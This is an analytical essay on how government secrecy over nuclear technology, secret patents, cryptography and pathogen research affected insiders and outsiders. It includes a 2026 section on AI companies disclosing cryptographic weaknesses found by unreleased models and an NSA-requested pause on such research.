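To get this access, a company applied for a permit. Its staff went through background checks, and it had to guard the information, which it could lose if the government revoked the permit. The Atomic Energy Commission's *12th report*, from soon after the act, describes the first three construction permits for power reactors and rising demand from industry for classified information.

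The permits excluded data on weapons, on the gaseous diffusion process that the government used to enrich uranium, and on naval reactors. Naval reactors closely resembled the power plants that utilities would soon buy, so the Navy's contractors had commercially useful knowledge that a competitor could not get with a permit.

Members of Congress had worried that the few contractors who knew the secret data would use their head start to build harmful monopolies. So the 1954 act let the commission declare an important patent "affected with the public interest" and license it to other companies for a reasonable royalty. This power was temporary, and according to *AEC Omnibus Legislation-1969* (1969), the record of a congressional hearing, the commission asked for an extension in June 1969.

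### General Electric and Westinghouse

Westinghouse's first power plant grew out of naval work. According to *Part IV* of a commission progress report from early 1954, the government canceled a reactor for a large ship and decided to build an early demonstration power plant instead. The job went to Westinghouse, which was already building naval reactors. The plant opened at Shippingport, Pennsylvania, in 1957, and the government paid for most of the reactor. General Electric developed a different design, the boiling-water reactor, after experiments at the government's Argonne laboratory.

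Secrecy gave both companies a head start of several years, since the law kept their rivals from learning the subject. But they also knew the customers, having sold turbines and generators to utilities for decades, and the Navy and the commission paid for much of their early development. In the 1960s both companies sold utilities complete nuclear plants at fixed prices and took heavy losses that a smaller firm could not have survived.

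Events after the government opened the field help to separate these causes. By 1955 the commission had declassified most of its reactor literature, and a dozen industrial groups had already signed agreements to study the technology. If secrecy had been the main barrier, many firms should have entered and stayed. Several tried. Atomics International and Allis-Chalmers, for example, built small power reactors and then left the business. Westinghouse and General Electric built most of the country's nuclear plants. Only two other companies, Babcock & Wilcox and Combustion Engineering, sold large water-cooled reactors to American utilities for long, and both had also worked for the Navy.

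This suggests that secrecy affected who started first more than who could afford to continue. Secrecy may still have influenced who continued, because a classified Navy contract gave a company both money and permission to learn. All four of the lasting suppliers had done naval work, and historians can't easily tell whether the money or the permission helped them more.

### The end of private centrifuge research

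In 1960 several American companies wanted to start research on the gas centrifuge. A centrifuge plant could be small and easy to hide, but the commission found it hard to refuse because private companies in Western Europe had done much of the recent work and the U.S. government wanted American firms to win the world market for nuclear technology.

The commission's first solution was to extend its access permits. From April 1961, a company needed a permit for centrifuge work even if it wanted no government data. The staff also proposed that each company hand over all its technical results and let the government use its inventions for a royalty.

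By 1964 the commission's contractors were well ahead of the private companies, and the staff saw less reason to share. They proposed to stop giving companies the government's centrifuge data and to put the companies' own research under a stricter rule, Part 26. The staff also considered forbidding private people to share or receive any centrifuge data. They rejected the idea because it would force a court to ask whether the government was taking property without due process or payment.

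Industry had an early say in Part 26. The commission sent the draft privately to the Atomic Industrial Forum, which represented the big utilities and equipment makers. The Forum objected that companies would have to reveal trade secrets, which the commission had not always kept from their competitors. The commission addressed each of the Forum's criticisms in the next draft. Hewlett quotes a member's report that the participants were "very much pleased", and his footnote lists a letter from a General Electric official.

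The public did not see the proposal until 1967. The New York City Bar Association and the American Civil Liberties Union then called it unconstitutional, and even the Forum suggested that the commission ask Congress for clearer authority. In January 1969 the commissioners sent the legal questions out for more study, and the rule never took effect.

But even without the rule, the commission persuaded the companies to stop, which left its own contractors as the only Americans developing the centrifuge. The commission had a serious reason, as the technology's later spread through Khan's network showed. But stopping the companies set American industry back considerably, because foreign companies kept going. The first commercial centrifuge plant in the United States opened in New Mexico in 2010, and it belongs to Urenco, a European company.

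### KMS Fusion and the laboratory's patents

Late in 1969 a Michigan company, KMS Industries, consulted the commission about its fusion research, which explored whether laser pulses could heat fuel pellets until the atoms fused and released energy. Because this work could also help in designing a hydrogen bomb, the commission considered the company's results born secret. Without Part 26, the commission controlled such private research through contracts that paid the company nothing but gave the government a legal hold on the results.

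The government already had its own program. In the late 1950s John Nuckolls, a weapons scientist at Livermore, had thought of using lasers to heat the inside of a small cavity that held the fuel. KMS used a method that the physicist Keith Brueckner had developed, in which the beams struck the fuel pellet directly.

Last Tech Age's *KMS Fusion* gives the fullest account from the company's side. It is by Charles Armentrout, who led the KMS physics group in the late 1980s. He writes that the government tried to classify Brueckner's method because Brueckner had once worked at Los Alamos. Officials also tried to take the company's notes and refused to let it see laser-fusion data. Brueckner could publish only after the government had let Nuckolls publish in 1972. KMS continued despite these restrictions, and in 1974 it reported the first fusion reactions produced with a laser. Its founder, Keeve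 Siegel, had put his fortune into the company. He had a fatal stroke in 1975 while asking Congress for support.

Armentrout joined KMS in 1986 and learned its early history from colleagues, whom he clearly admires. But he blames the company's managers. When Livermore scientists asked to check the 1974 results, KMS hid its mirror system in a closet and put guards at the door. A later chief executive threatened to get a rival laboratory's funding cut unless it supported KMS. The company's infrared laser was also the wrong kind, because infrared beams heat the fuel too early. KMS lost its federal funding in 1990 and closed.

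The born-secret rule hurt KMS in its first years by making it depend on a government that ran a competing program. The rule explains less about the company's failure in 1990, when its laser was out of date and it had made many enemies.

Commercial work on Livermore's own method began much later. The cavity design stayed secret until the early 1990s. In December 2022 the laboratory used such a cavity to get more energy from a fusion reaction than its lasers had delivered. The lead designer, Andrea Kritcher, then co-founded Inertia Enterprises to build power plants that use the method. According to *Inertia Enterprises formed to commercialize fusion energy* (2025), a first-of-its-kind arrangement with the laboratory allowed her to co-found the company.

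Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory (LLNL) and Inertia announced their partnership on April 14, 2026. It includes a license for nearly 200 patents and exclusive rights to some key inventions, according to DanvilleSanRamon's *LLNL enters landmark partnership with commercial fusion company* (2026). Inertia had raised $450 million by then, Energy Digital reports.

KMS had to fight for the right to use its own idea, while Inertia could license the laboratory's. Anyone can now read the patents, so the insider's advantage comes not from secrecy but from exclusive rights and Kritcher's experience in a laboratory that had this method largely to itself for decades. Another startup, Pacific Fusion, also has a way to work with the government. In August 2026 it signed a collaboration agreement with the NNSA (2026), the agency that oversees the US weapons laboratories, though the agreement commits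 no money and is only a first step.

### SILEX

Australian scientists developed SILEX, a way of enriching uranium with lasers, in 1992. Their company, Silex Systems, signed an agreement with the United States Enrichment Corporation, which had taken over the American government's enrichment plants. In May 2000 Australia and the United States agreed to cooperate on the technology so that a company could use it in America.

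On June 26, 2001, the Department of Energy announced that some privately developed information about SILEX was Restricted Data. Secrecy News' *DOE Classifies Privately Held Info* (2001) called this the first such use of the Atomic Energy Act in more than twenty years. The newsletter later described the case as unique, then corrected itself because the head of the department's classification office remembered at least one other, which involved a similar laser process. According to Laser Focus World's *Laser Isotope Separation*, a Greenpeace report dates the SILEX classification to 1996.

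The Australians kept their invention after it was classified, but they had to develop it under both governments' security rules, so they needed partners whom Washington trusted. After the deal with the enrichment corporation, General Electric took over the work and agreed to pay Silex Systems royalties of up to 12 percent. The Federation of American Scientists reported that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission later licensed General Electric and its Japanese partner, Hitachi, to build a SILEX plant in North Carolina. Arms control groups, including the federation, had argued that the process would make it easier for other countries to get nuclear weapons.

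An outsider's invention had now ended up with one of the oldest nuclear contractors, which seemed to confirm the critics' prediction. But the plant in North Carolina was never built, and in 2021 Silex Systems and Cameco, a Canadian uranium company, bought out General Electric and Hitachi. Classification may even have helped the inventors by making their process harder for competitors to copy. They fared much better than KMS, perhaps partly because no government laboratory was promoting a rival version of SILEX at the time.

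### What the House committee found about secret patents

Secrecy orders affected far more inventors than the born-secret rule did. The House committee counted 3,435 orders in force in mid-1951 and 6,149 at the end of 1958. The number then fell and stayed between 4,100 and 5,100 for two decades.

Most secrecy orders went to applicants who already worked with classified information. In fiscal year 1979 the patent office received 107,409 applications and showed 4,829 of them to the defense agencies, which asked for secrecy on 243. Of these, 200 arrived with classification markings, usually because the applicant was the government or one of its contractors. The other 43 had none. Officials called inventors outside the classified world "John Does".

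The committee concluded that the system was "heavily weighted against private inventors". A contractor could still sell to the Pentagon, but a private inventor might have no customers except the public, whom the order forbade him to approach.

David Pelton Moore was one of these outsiders. He had invented an explosive that used rubber as a binder, and in 1955 the United Mine Workers union was interested in paying to produce it. He applied for a patent, received a secrecy order in March 1956 that lasted about a year, and lost the deal. Years earlier, he had given the Navy a free sample to test. The results were good. The government classified them and sent them to 43 of its laboratories and contractors but not to Moore, who did not learn of them for 19 years. He was 102 and still suing the government for using his invention when the committee published its report.

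The law provided for compensation, but few inventors claimed it. The Defense Department had received 29 claims since 1945, about one for every thousand orders. It had denied ten and settled eight, five of them only after the inventor sued. Five more were in court. Two of the largest settlements went to big companies. International Telephone and Telegraph got $1 million plus yearly payments for a radar invention, and General Electric got $400,000 plus $875,000 for future use of another. The Army's lawyers noted that these payments were mostly for the government's use of the invention and only partly for the secrecy.

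The committee also found that three inventors had appealed to the Secretary of Commerce since 1958, and all three got their secrecy orders withdrawn before the secretary ruled. Secrecy also harmed some insiders. Conductron, a Michigan company, made magnetic tiles that absorbed radar signals and sold them for a military aircraft. It told the Air Force that the tiles also had commercial uses, but it could not tell most engineers that they existed.

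The committee relied on testimony and a few cases, so it could not say how much secrecy orders changed what companies invented. Evidence from the Second World War is better, because the government imposed many orders and then lifted nearly all of them at once.

### The wartime orders

The patent office issued about 11,200 secrecy orders during World War II and canceled most of those still in force on November 30, 1945. In *The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation* (2022), Duke University economist Daniel Gross used these orders to study how secrecy affects inventors. He identified 8,475 of the affected applications in government archives. He left out the Manhattan Project's patents, which the government kept secret after the war.

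Gross compared companies that had at least one patent before the war and at least one secrecy order during it. For each field a company worked in, he measured the share of its wartime applications that became secret and checked whether it still patented in that field after the war. If secrecy did no lasting harm, that share should not affect whether the company kept patenting there.

The table gives his estimates for 1946 to 1950. Each compares a company whose wartime applications in a field were all made secret with one that had almost none made secret.

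| Companies | Change in the chance of patenting in that field |
|---|---|
| All | 27 percentage points lower |
| No wartime research contract | 40 points lower |
| Wartime research contract | 12 points higher, but possibly by chance |
| Fewer than 20 patents before the war | 67 points lower |
| 20 or more patents before the war | 22 points lower, but possibly by chance |

The harm lasted until at least 1960 and fell mainly on small companies and companies without a government research contract. This is the best evidence that secrecy orders favored insiders. But the estimates for large companies and contractors are imprecise, so these groups may also have been harmed.

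Gross also searched the product catalogs of Du Pont, the chemical company that received the most secrecy orders, for 572 new chemical terms from wartime patents. Almost none of the terms from secret patents appeared in the 1944 and 1946 catalogs, but by 1949 they appeared about as often as terms from other patents. Secrecy therefore probably kept even the biggest company from selling some products for a few years, though a company of that size could wait.

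Secrecy also kept other inventors from building on hidden patents. Gross found that among companies without research contracts, secret patents from 1945, which soon became public, were nearly 15 percent more likely to be cited by later patents than those from 1940, which had stayed secret for years. He found no such gap for contractors, who could ask permission to share a secret invention with military suppliers. He concludes that the country lost a generation of follow-on inventions to secrecy, though inventors returned to the ideas once they were public. In a 2020 working paper, Gaétan de Rassenfosse and two co-authors used orders issued under the 1951 act to argue that publishing patents helps later inventors.

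Secrecy achieved its main purpose. New technical words from the titles of secret patents became common in books and other patents only from 1945, when the orders ended.

These findings have two main limits. Patents can't show whether a company stopped inventing or merely stopped applying for patents. Gross thinks many small companies did cut back on inventing, since large ones would find it easier to switch to trade secrets. The government also tended to restrict the more important applications. Gross tried to deal with this by comparing companies and patents by how much secrecy they faced, which reduces the problem but doesn't eliminate it.

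The patent office now issues far fewer secrecy orders. From 2005 to 2015 it imposed secrecy on 1,171 of 5.8 million applications, about one in 5,000, compared with about one in 25 during the war. But because renewals keep older orders in effect, 6,471 were in force at the end of fiscal year 2024, more than at the 1958 peak in the committee's figures.

In 2012, after members of Congress raised the idea, the patent office asked whether it should also impose secrecy on inventions that mattered to the economy. Companies and associations of patent owners and lawyers objected that this would discourage research and keep inventors from learning about new technology. Gross thinks some established companies could gain from such a policy if it hurt their rivals more than it hurt them, but the established companies that responded did not ask for it.

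## Cryptography: controls on knowledge that could be copied

A government that learns how a nuclear bomb works still needs uranium and factories to build one, but someone who learns a good encryption method needs only a computer to use it, because the method is a set of instructions for scrambling a message. Cryptographic secrets should therefore be harder to control than nuclear ones, and their holders should lose more when the secrets leak.

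The US National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects the government's own, tried to control cryptographic knowledge even though it could be copied. The House Committee on Government Operations recorded the agency's two worries in 1980. One was that foreign governments might learn from open research that their codes were weak and switch to better ones. The other was that researchers might publish principles that the US government used in its own codes, which would help other countries attack them.

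### What the agencies knew first

Until the 1970s, as far as the public knew, two people who wanted to exchange coded messages first had to share a secret key, the number that controls the scrambling. Around 1969 James Ellis, of the British signals intelligence agency GCHQ, realized that a receiver could instead publish one key for scrambling messages and keep a different one secret for unscrambling them. This method, public-key encryption, lets strangers communicate securely and now protects most connections to websites.

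Ellis showed that the idea was possible but had no practical method. Clifford Cocks, a GCHQ mathematician, found one in 1973. In a toy version, the receiver picks two prime numbers, 3 and 11, and publishes their product, 33, along with the number 3. To send the number 4, someone cubes it to get 64, divides by 33 and sends the remainder, 31. The receiver raises 31 to the seventh power, divides by 33 and gets a remainder of 4. The secret number, 7, is easy to calculate from the two primes, but nobody knows a practical way for ordinary computers to find it from the product alone when the primes are hundreds of digits long.

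GCHQ kept the work secret. Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman of Stanford University published the idea of public-key encryption in 1976. In 1977 Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman of MIT found essentially the same method as Cocks, now known as RSA after their initials. GCHQ did not reveal that it had been first until December 1997, a few weeks after Ellis died.

GCHQ gained little from knowing about public-key encryption years before outsiders rediscovered it, because computers of the early 1970s were too slow for the method to be of much use. MIT patented RSA in the United States, and the outsiders who invented RSA made money by founding a company that licensed it to much of the software industry until the patent expired in 2000.

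Another secret, worth more to its holders, was an attack now known as differential cryptanalysis. IBM designers discovered it in 1974 while working on the cipher that became the Data Encryption Standard (DES), which the US government adopted in 1977 for its unclassified data. The attacker gets the cipher to encrypt many pairs of messages that differ in a chosen way, then compares the results. Differences that appear in the output more often than chance would predict reveal parts of the key. IBM chose the substitution tables inside DES to weaken these patterns and, at the NSA's request, did not say why.

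Eli Biham and Adi Shamir, working in Israel, rediscovered the attack and published it in 1990, ending a lead of about 16 years that the United States had held over other countries. The attack worked well against ciphers whose designers had not known about it. FEAL, which the Japanese telephone company NTT had published a few years earlier, could be broken with a few thousand chosen messages. DES resisted the attack far better. Don Coppersmith, one of the IBM designers, explained in 1994 that publishing the reasons for DES's design would have revealed the attack and ended the American lead.

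The silence also misled people about DES. Its tables made the cipher stronger, but because nobody would explain them, critics suspected that the NSA had hidden a weakness in them. The critics had better reason to worry about the length of the key. A Senate committee found in 1978 that the NSA had not tampered with the design but had convinced IBM that a shorter key would be enough. Diffie and Hellman had estimated in 1977 that a machine costing $20 million could try every possible key in about a day.

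### Warnings to researchers

In July 1977 an NSA employee, Joseph Meyer, wrote to the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers, a professional society that was about to hold a conference on cryptography. He warned that scientists who discussed their cryptographic research could be breaking export law. A Senate committee concluded that Meyer had written on his own initiative as a member of the society. But the recipients couldn't know that, and for a while MIT stopped mailing out copies of the RSA paper. Stanford's lawyers thought Hellman's group could legally speak at the conference, but advised Hellman to present two students' work himself, because the university could defend a professor more easily.

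The next year the NSA obtained secrecy orders on two patent applications from outside classified research. George Davida, a professor at the University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee, had filed one for a cipher device he designed with federal research money. Four inventors led by Carl Nicolai had filed the other for a device they had built to scramble radio conversations.

Admiral Bobby Inman, the agency's director, later called the Davida order a bureaucratic error. Middle managers had requested it although the material was already in the open literature, and the agency had no internal way to challenge their decision. Inman learned of the case through the press and set up a committee of senior staff to review such requests. The committee disagreed about Nicolai's device, so Inman asked for that order himself, on the principle that the agency should "err on the side of national security". The agency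 had both orders lifted before the end of 1978.

Publicity seems to have limited secrecy orders in a way that appeals rarely did. By 1980 the NSA had only seven orders in force, and six of them covered inventions more than 40 years old. The House committee commended the agency for this, but said nobody could excuse the Davida order as a well-meaning blunder, since the law makes an agency's head responsible for such requests.

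In 1978, though, Inman indicated to the journal *Science* that he would like powers similar to those the Atomic Energy Commission had held. He said the government could classify private research in his field only through the patent and export laws. The House committee feared that the agency might get such powers without a vote, and warned Congress that cryptographic knowledge could become born secret "by regulation or by agreement".

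Research funding gave the NSA another way to influence cryptography research. The National Science Foundation, which paid for much of the academic work, had begun sending the cryptography proposals it received to the NSA for comment. In August 1980 an official at the foundation told Adleman that it would not fund parts of his proposal, citing only an "interagency matter". Inman phoned the next day to explain that the NSA wanted to fund the work itself. Adleman refused because he did not know what would happen to his funding if the NSA wanted to classify his results and he objected.

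The two sides settled on voluntary review. In 1981 a study group convened by the American Council on Education, an association of universities, recommended that authors send their cryptography papers to the NSA before publication. Authors could ignore the agency's objections. Davida, a member of the group, dissented.

The arrangement depended on goodwill and did not always prevent publication. In 1989 the NSA objected to a paper on new ciphers by Ralph Merkle, one of Hellman's former students, and Merkle's employer, Xerox, agreed not to publish it. A copy reached the programmer John Gilmore, who posted it on the internet, and no one was prosecuted.

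Sometimes the NSA took the researchers' side. In January 1987 the US Army had a secrecy order placed on a patent application by Shamir and two Israeli colleagues, who had already described their invention at conferences abroad. The order was lifted within days, reportedly with help from the NSA, which by then wanted researchers to keep sending it their papers.

### Counting keys

The NSA had much more control over products than over papers. The United States classed encryption as a munition, so a company needed a license to sell it abroad, and the State Department relied on the NSA's advice about which licenses to grant. In 1992 the government agreed with the software industry to quickly approve mass-market products with keys of 40 bits or shorter.

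A bit is a digit that is either 0 or 1, so each extra bit doubles the number of possible keys. An attacker who has no cleverer method tries one key after another until the message makes sense. In 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group, built a machine for less than $250,000 that tried about 90 billion DES keys a second. At that speed, three key lengths compare as follows:

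| Key length | Possible keys | Time to try them all |
|---|---|---|
| 40 bits | 2^40, or about 1.1 trillion | 12 seconds |
| 56 bits (DES) | 2^56, or about 72 quadrillion | 9 days |
| 128 bits | 2^128, or about 3.4 × 10^38 | 1.2 × 10^20 years |

An attacker who tries every key finds the right one, on average, halfway through the search. The foundation's machine found a test key in 56 hours, sooner than average by luck. A 56-bit key has 16 more bits than a 40-bit key, which multiplies the work by 65,536, so a search that took seconds takes days. A 128-bit key has 88 more bits than a 40-bit key, which multiplies the work by about 3 × 10^26, and no amount of money would have built a machine fast enough to search that many keys.

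Officials set the 40-bit limit so that the NSA could easily read traffic encrypted with exported products, but other people could read it too. In August 1995 the French computer scientist Damien Doligez took eight days to break a message encrypted by Netscape's exported web browser, using about 120 idle computers. In January 1997 Ian Goldberg, a Berkeley graduate student, broke a 40-bit test message in three and a half hours.

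US export rules restricted the sale of strong encryption abroad but not at home, so Netscape made two versions of its browser. Americans had to go to more trouble to get the strong version, and many ended up with the weak one, so the rules weakened their security too.

### A spare key for the government

Officials knew the limits on key length could not last, since computers kept getting faster. They proposed letting people use strong encryption if the government could get hold of the keys.

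In April 1993 the Clinton administration announced the Clipper chip, a device for encrypting telephone calls. The NSA had designed the chip's secret cipher. Two government agencies would each hold half of every chip's key, and police with legal authority for a wiretap could obtain both halves. AT&T, which had been planning to sell a telephone scrambler based on DES, agreed to use Clipper instead, and the government ordered thousands of the phones. Mykotronx, a California company that already worked for the NSA, made the chips.

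The following year Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T, found that users could prevent officials from recovering their keys. Each call carried a block of data that allowed officials to identify the chip and recover the key, and the receiving phone checked that the block was valid. The check was only 16 bits long, so a user could generate random blocks and find one that passed after about 65,000 tries. Officials would get nothing useful from that block. Few people outside the government bought Clipper phones anyway, so the favored firms had won a contract for a product with little public demand.

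Lotus, by then part of IBM, made its own bargain with the NSA. In January 1996 it announced that the international edition of Lotus Notes, a widely used program for email and shared documents, would use 64-bit keys. With each message, the software also sent 24 bits of the key, encrypted so that only the NSA could read them.

The foundation's machine would need about six and a half years to try every 64-bit key. The NSA already had 24 of the bits, so it had to find only 40, which would take the same machine 12 seconds. Customers therefore had real protection against criminals and business rivals but almost none against the United States. Ray Ozzie, the program's creator, described the arrangement publicly, but many customers missed the announcement. The arrangement caused a stir in Sweden in 1997, when a newspaper pointed out that members of parliament and the tax authorities used Notes.

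From January 1997 the government offered better license terms to the whole industry. Companies could export 56-bit products for two years if they promised to develop key recovery, a way for someone other than the user to retrieve the key. Each license lasted six months, and officials checked the company's progress before renewing it. A product that already had approved key recovery could use keys of any length.

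These licenses came close to the favoritism that critics of secrecy expect. Trusted Information Systems, a Maryland company founded by a former NSA official, was among the first to get one, and it also sold key recovery software. A company that refused to cooperate could sell only 40-bit products abroad. The terms were public and any company could accept them, but a license required a product that served the government's interests, and a company that changed its mind could lose its foreign market within six months.

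The favored companies soon lost their advantage. In September 1998 the government let everyone export 56-bit products without promising key recovery, and allowed stronger ones for banks, insurers and some other customers. The rules had also helped foreign competitors. Brokat, a German company, sold banks 128-bit security that American suppliers could not easily offer.

### Books, disks and judges

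Publishers could print an encryption program in a book and sell it anywhere. In 1994 the State Department told Philip Karn, an engineer, that he needed no license to export a textbook containing the source code of several ciphers, but would need one for a disk with the same code, even though anyone abroad could type it in from the book. Supporters of Phil Zimmermann, who had released a free email encryption program called PGP in 1991, legally exported its code in printed books, which volunteers in Europe scanned. Federal prosecutors investigated for three years whether Zimmermann broke export law when the program spread abroad, then closed the case without charges in January 1996.

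Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, wrote a cipher called Snuffle and asked the State Department whether he could publish it. Officials told him he would need a license, as an arms dealer would, so he sued in 1995 to challenge the rule itself.

In May 1999 a federal appeals court in San Francisco ruled for Bernstein by two votes to one. The majority held that cryptographers use source code to express scientific ideas, much as mathematicians use equations. Requiring a license to publish it was therefore a prior restraint, which courts allow only with strict safeguards. The export rules set no firm deadline for decisions, gave officials almost unlimited discretion and did not let applicants challenge a refusal in court. The dissenting judge thought source code was mainly a tool for making a computer encrypt data.

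The full court withdrew the ruling that September to rehear the case, and the government relaxed its rules before the rehearing. Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, had more success with the First Amendment argument in a second case. He wanted to put encryption programs on a website for a course on computers and the law. In April 2000 another appeals court ruled that the First Amendment protects source code, but it left the lower court to decide how the new rules affected Junger.

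### Why the controls gave way

By the late 1990s, outsiders had shown that the controls did not keep strong encryption from foreigners. In June 1999, researchers at George Washington University, working with an American company that sold encryption software, counted 805 foreign encryption products from 35 countries. At least 167 of them used strong ciphers that American companies could not freely export. The company had an interest in the result, and the count did not measure the products' quality, but foreign governments and criminals could clearly get strong encryption from many sources.

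In 1996 a committee of the National Research Council, which advises the government on science, recommended relaxing the export rules. Thirteen of its 16 members had received security clearances and secret briefings, and they concluded that the public could debate the policy reasonably without the classified material. This is unusually direct evidence on whether secret facts would have changed an outsider's mind, although it comes from one committee and one technology.

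Kapoor and Narayanan predict that a government whose controls leak will respond with stricter ones. American officials did so at first. As the 40-bit limit became useless, they proposed Clipper and then key recovery. In September 1997 the House Intelligence Committee approved a bill that would have extended an export control to every American user by banning domestic sales of encryption unless the authorities could get immediate access to the contents.

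But Congress did not pass the bill. Another House committee rejected a similar proposal two weeks later by 35 votes to 16, after software companies and civil liberties groups had campaigned against it. By 1999 more than half of the House had sponsored a bill to loosen the export rules. France, which had long been stricter than the United States, had just relaxed its restrictions. In September 1999 the White House announced that it would loosen the US export rules too.

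The new rules took effect in January 2000. Companies could export products with keys of any length to most customers after a single technical review, and programmers could publish source code online if they told the government where they had posted it. Exports to a few embargoed countries remained banned.

The retreat had more than one cause. The Bernstein ruling had threatened the rules for four months when the White House acted, but it concerned source code, and software companies mostly cared about finished products. Foreign competition mattered more to them, and they had the money to lobby. Many large companies also needed strong encryption for online shopping and banking. Nuclear outsiders had rarely had such allies, because hardly any business needed a bomb design.

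While the controls lasted, the NSA's advice gave it most of the power to decide which products companies could sell abroad. After 2000 it sought access to encrypted communications in other ways. Documents that former contractor Edward Snowden leaked in 2013 described a covert program, costing about $250 million a year, to make commercial encryption easier to break. Companies had at least known when they were refused a license, but customers could not object to weaknesses they did not know about.

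### What the weak ciphers left behind

Software makers kept the export ciphers in their programs after 2000 so that new software would still work with old. In March 2015 researchers in France and at Microsoft announced FREAK, an attack on this leftover code. When a browser connects to a website, the two agree on which cipher to use. The attacker sits between them and changes the browser's request to ask for the export version of RSA, in which the published product of two primes is only 512 bits long. A flaw in several browsers made them accept the weak key even though they had not asked for it. The attacker then finds the two primes, which took about half a day and $100 of rented computing time. More than a third of the secure websites that researchers scanned still accepted the weak version, including the NSA's own public site.

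Two months later another team published Logjam, an attack on the key exchange method that Diffie and Hellman had invented. Export rules had limited that method to 512 bits as well, and most of the vulnerable websites used the same 512-bit prime. After a week of calculations for that prime, the researchers could break an individual connection in about a minute. They estimated that an attacker could break connections to 7 percent of the million most popular websites this way.

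FREAK and Logjam harmed people the export rules were never meant to restrict, 15 years after the rules had ended. Software makers share the blame for keeping obsolete code, but there would have been much less of it without the rules.

### Weaknesses found by unreleased models

The question of who may know about weak encryption returned on December 2, 2026, when the NSA and two other US agencies announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some of the cryptography in use. Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds*, report that the agencies saw no immediate and widespread threat. But the NSA told operators of the government's most sensitive networks to speed up their move to post-quantum encryption, which is designed to withstand future quantum computers.

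Three days later OpenAI and Anthropic (2026) confirmed in a joint statement that the discoveries were theirs. Researchers at each company had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. The companies told the US government first and consulted it about what to disclose and when. They did not name the algorithms, and they are withholding their methods and the exact dates of the discoveries.

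The companies said they look for weaknesses to learn what a model can do before they release it and to give defenders time to act. They did not explain why they are withholding the methods, but attackers need those details, while defenders can switch to the post-quantum standards, which rely on different mathematics, without knowing what is wrong with the old systems. Both companies plan to move their own systems to these standards in the first half of 2027 and are adding safeguards to keep their models from helping anyone attack widely used cryptography.

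Withholding the methods cannot protect everything. The NSA warned that adversaries are already collecting encrypted messages to read later, and switching to new encryption does not protect messages they have already copied.

On November 30, Anthropic did publish another discovery, a theoretical attack on lattice cryptography, the mathematics behind some of the new post-quantum standards. It had first shown the attack to the government and a group of outside cryptographers. The attack would need a quantum computer far beyond any that exists. Other experts could read the papers, and several said the company had caused needless alarm. Only a small circle knows enough to have the same debate about the weaknesses that affect systems in use today.

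That circle includes staff at the two companies and US officials. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that the private talks date back to the summer and that Google, to a lesser extent, also told the government about its progress. The United States told Britain's National Cyber Security Centre about the discovery through classified channels, according to *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (Martin, 2026). Ollie Whitehouse, the agency's chief technology officer, called the discovery new and valid but would not name the algorithms, so banks and most academic cryptographers cannot check his claim.

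The government has also tried to prevent further discoveries. Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), a Reuters story, cites two unnamed sources as saying that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic paused their AI research on cryptography at the NSA's request. Anthropic's pause began in October. The agency is considering whether to require security clearances for the most sensitive work and to demand that it see any significant finding first. It may also want companies to limit what their customers can do. Reuters could not establish whether these would be formal rules or who would enforce them.

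Shafi Goldwasser, an MIT cryptographer who won the Turing Award, computing's highest honor, argues against slowing the research. Her *Fortune* article *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (Goldwasser, 2026), published two days after the agencies' announcement, accepts that researchers should be careful about how they disclose a weakness in a working system, since defenders need time to fix it. But she argues that people trust a cipher because many experts have tried and failed to break it. If legitimate researchers stop trying, adversaries can carry on, and nobody can confine a mathematical discovery to one country or a few laboratories. The article discloses that Goldwasser co-founded a company that sells encryption products, but this argument does not depend on whose products people buy.

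OpenAI and Anthropic cited Goldwasser's argument in their joint statement. If the Reuters account is right, they had already stopped the research Goldwasser defends.

The security expert Christopher Soghoian told Reuters that the NSA's effort would fail because foreign companies would do the same work. "There is no way to maintain a monopoly over math," he said. IBM and the NSA did keep differential cryptanalysis to themselves for about 16 years, but very few people elsewhere were looking for it. Many more are looking now, with tools that improve every few months. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, guesses in *AI Research Into Cryptography Is Paused* (2026) that Chinese models would take about a year to make the same discoveries, while the investor Nic Carter puts the lag at six to nine months. Mowshowitz thinks a pause could still be worthwhile if the consequences of a break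 are bad enough. But a pause would leave defenders unsure what will break and when, and others might find the weaknesses first.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has said that the government is right to decide how such work proceeds and "who sees what when". His company's agreement carries limited weight, because developers have reason to comply with Washington's requests after the June export order on Anthropic's models. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) describes how that order led to the models' withdrawal worldwide. VandeHei likens the NSA's scrutiny of unreleased models to "a secret regulatory regime", though he approves of how the agency has handled the encryption findings.

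If the proposals became binding, the NSA would gain much of the authority over private research that Inman wanted in 1978. A Reuters source said some non-American cryptographers could have their own work classified and lose the right to read it.

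## Pathogen research: control without general classification

The United States has no born-secret rule for biology. Scientists may publish almost everything they learn about germs, but the government controls who may keep the dangerous ones and which experiments federal money pays for. These controls are narrower than those on bomb designs or encryption, so their record may help show whether a government can reduce a danger without gathering power for itself and a few favored institutions.

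### Openness as the default

In the early 1980s, American officials worried that the Soviet Union was collecting technology from US universities. In 1982, a National Academy of Sciences panel led by Dale Corson, a former president of Cornell University, concluded that a lot of technology had reached the Soviets but that open science had contributed little.

President Reagan's 1985 directive to leave unclassified fundamental research open followed from that finding. *National Policy on the Transfer of Scientific, Technical and Engineering Information* (NSDD-189) requires agencies to decide whether to classify research before they award a grant, and it bars restrictions on unclassified research "except as provided in applicable U.S. Statutes".

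Scientists had lobbied hard for this rule, according to *Ensuring that fundamental research remains unrestricted*, an editorial in *Physics Today*. But *Continuing debate over science and secrecy*, published soon afterward in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, warned that the directive and its cover memorandum contained a loophole. The exception for statutes is wide, since export law already fell under it and Congress could add more laws.

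Under the directive, officials who want to keep a university's results secret must classify the project, which means clearances, guarded rooms and often losing the scientists who want to publish. Because this is inconvenient, biology has stayed mostly open, and the government has looked for other things to control.

### Licenses for people and laboratories

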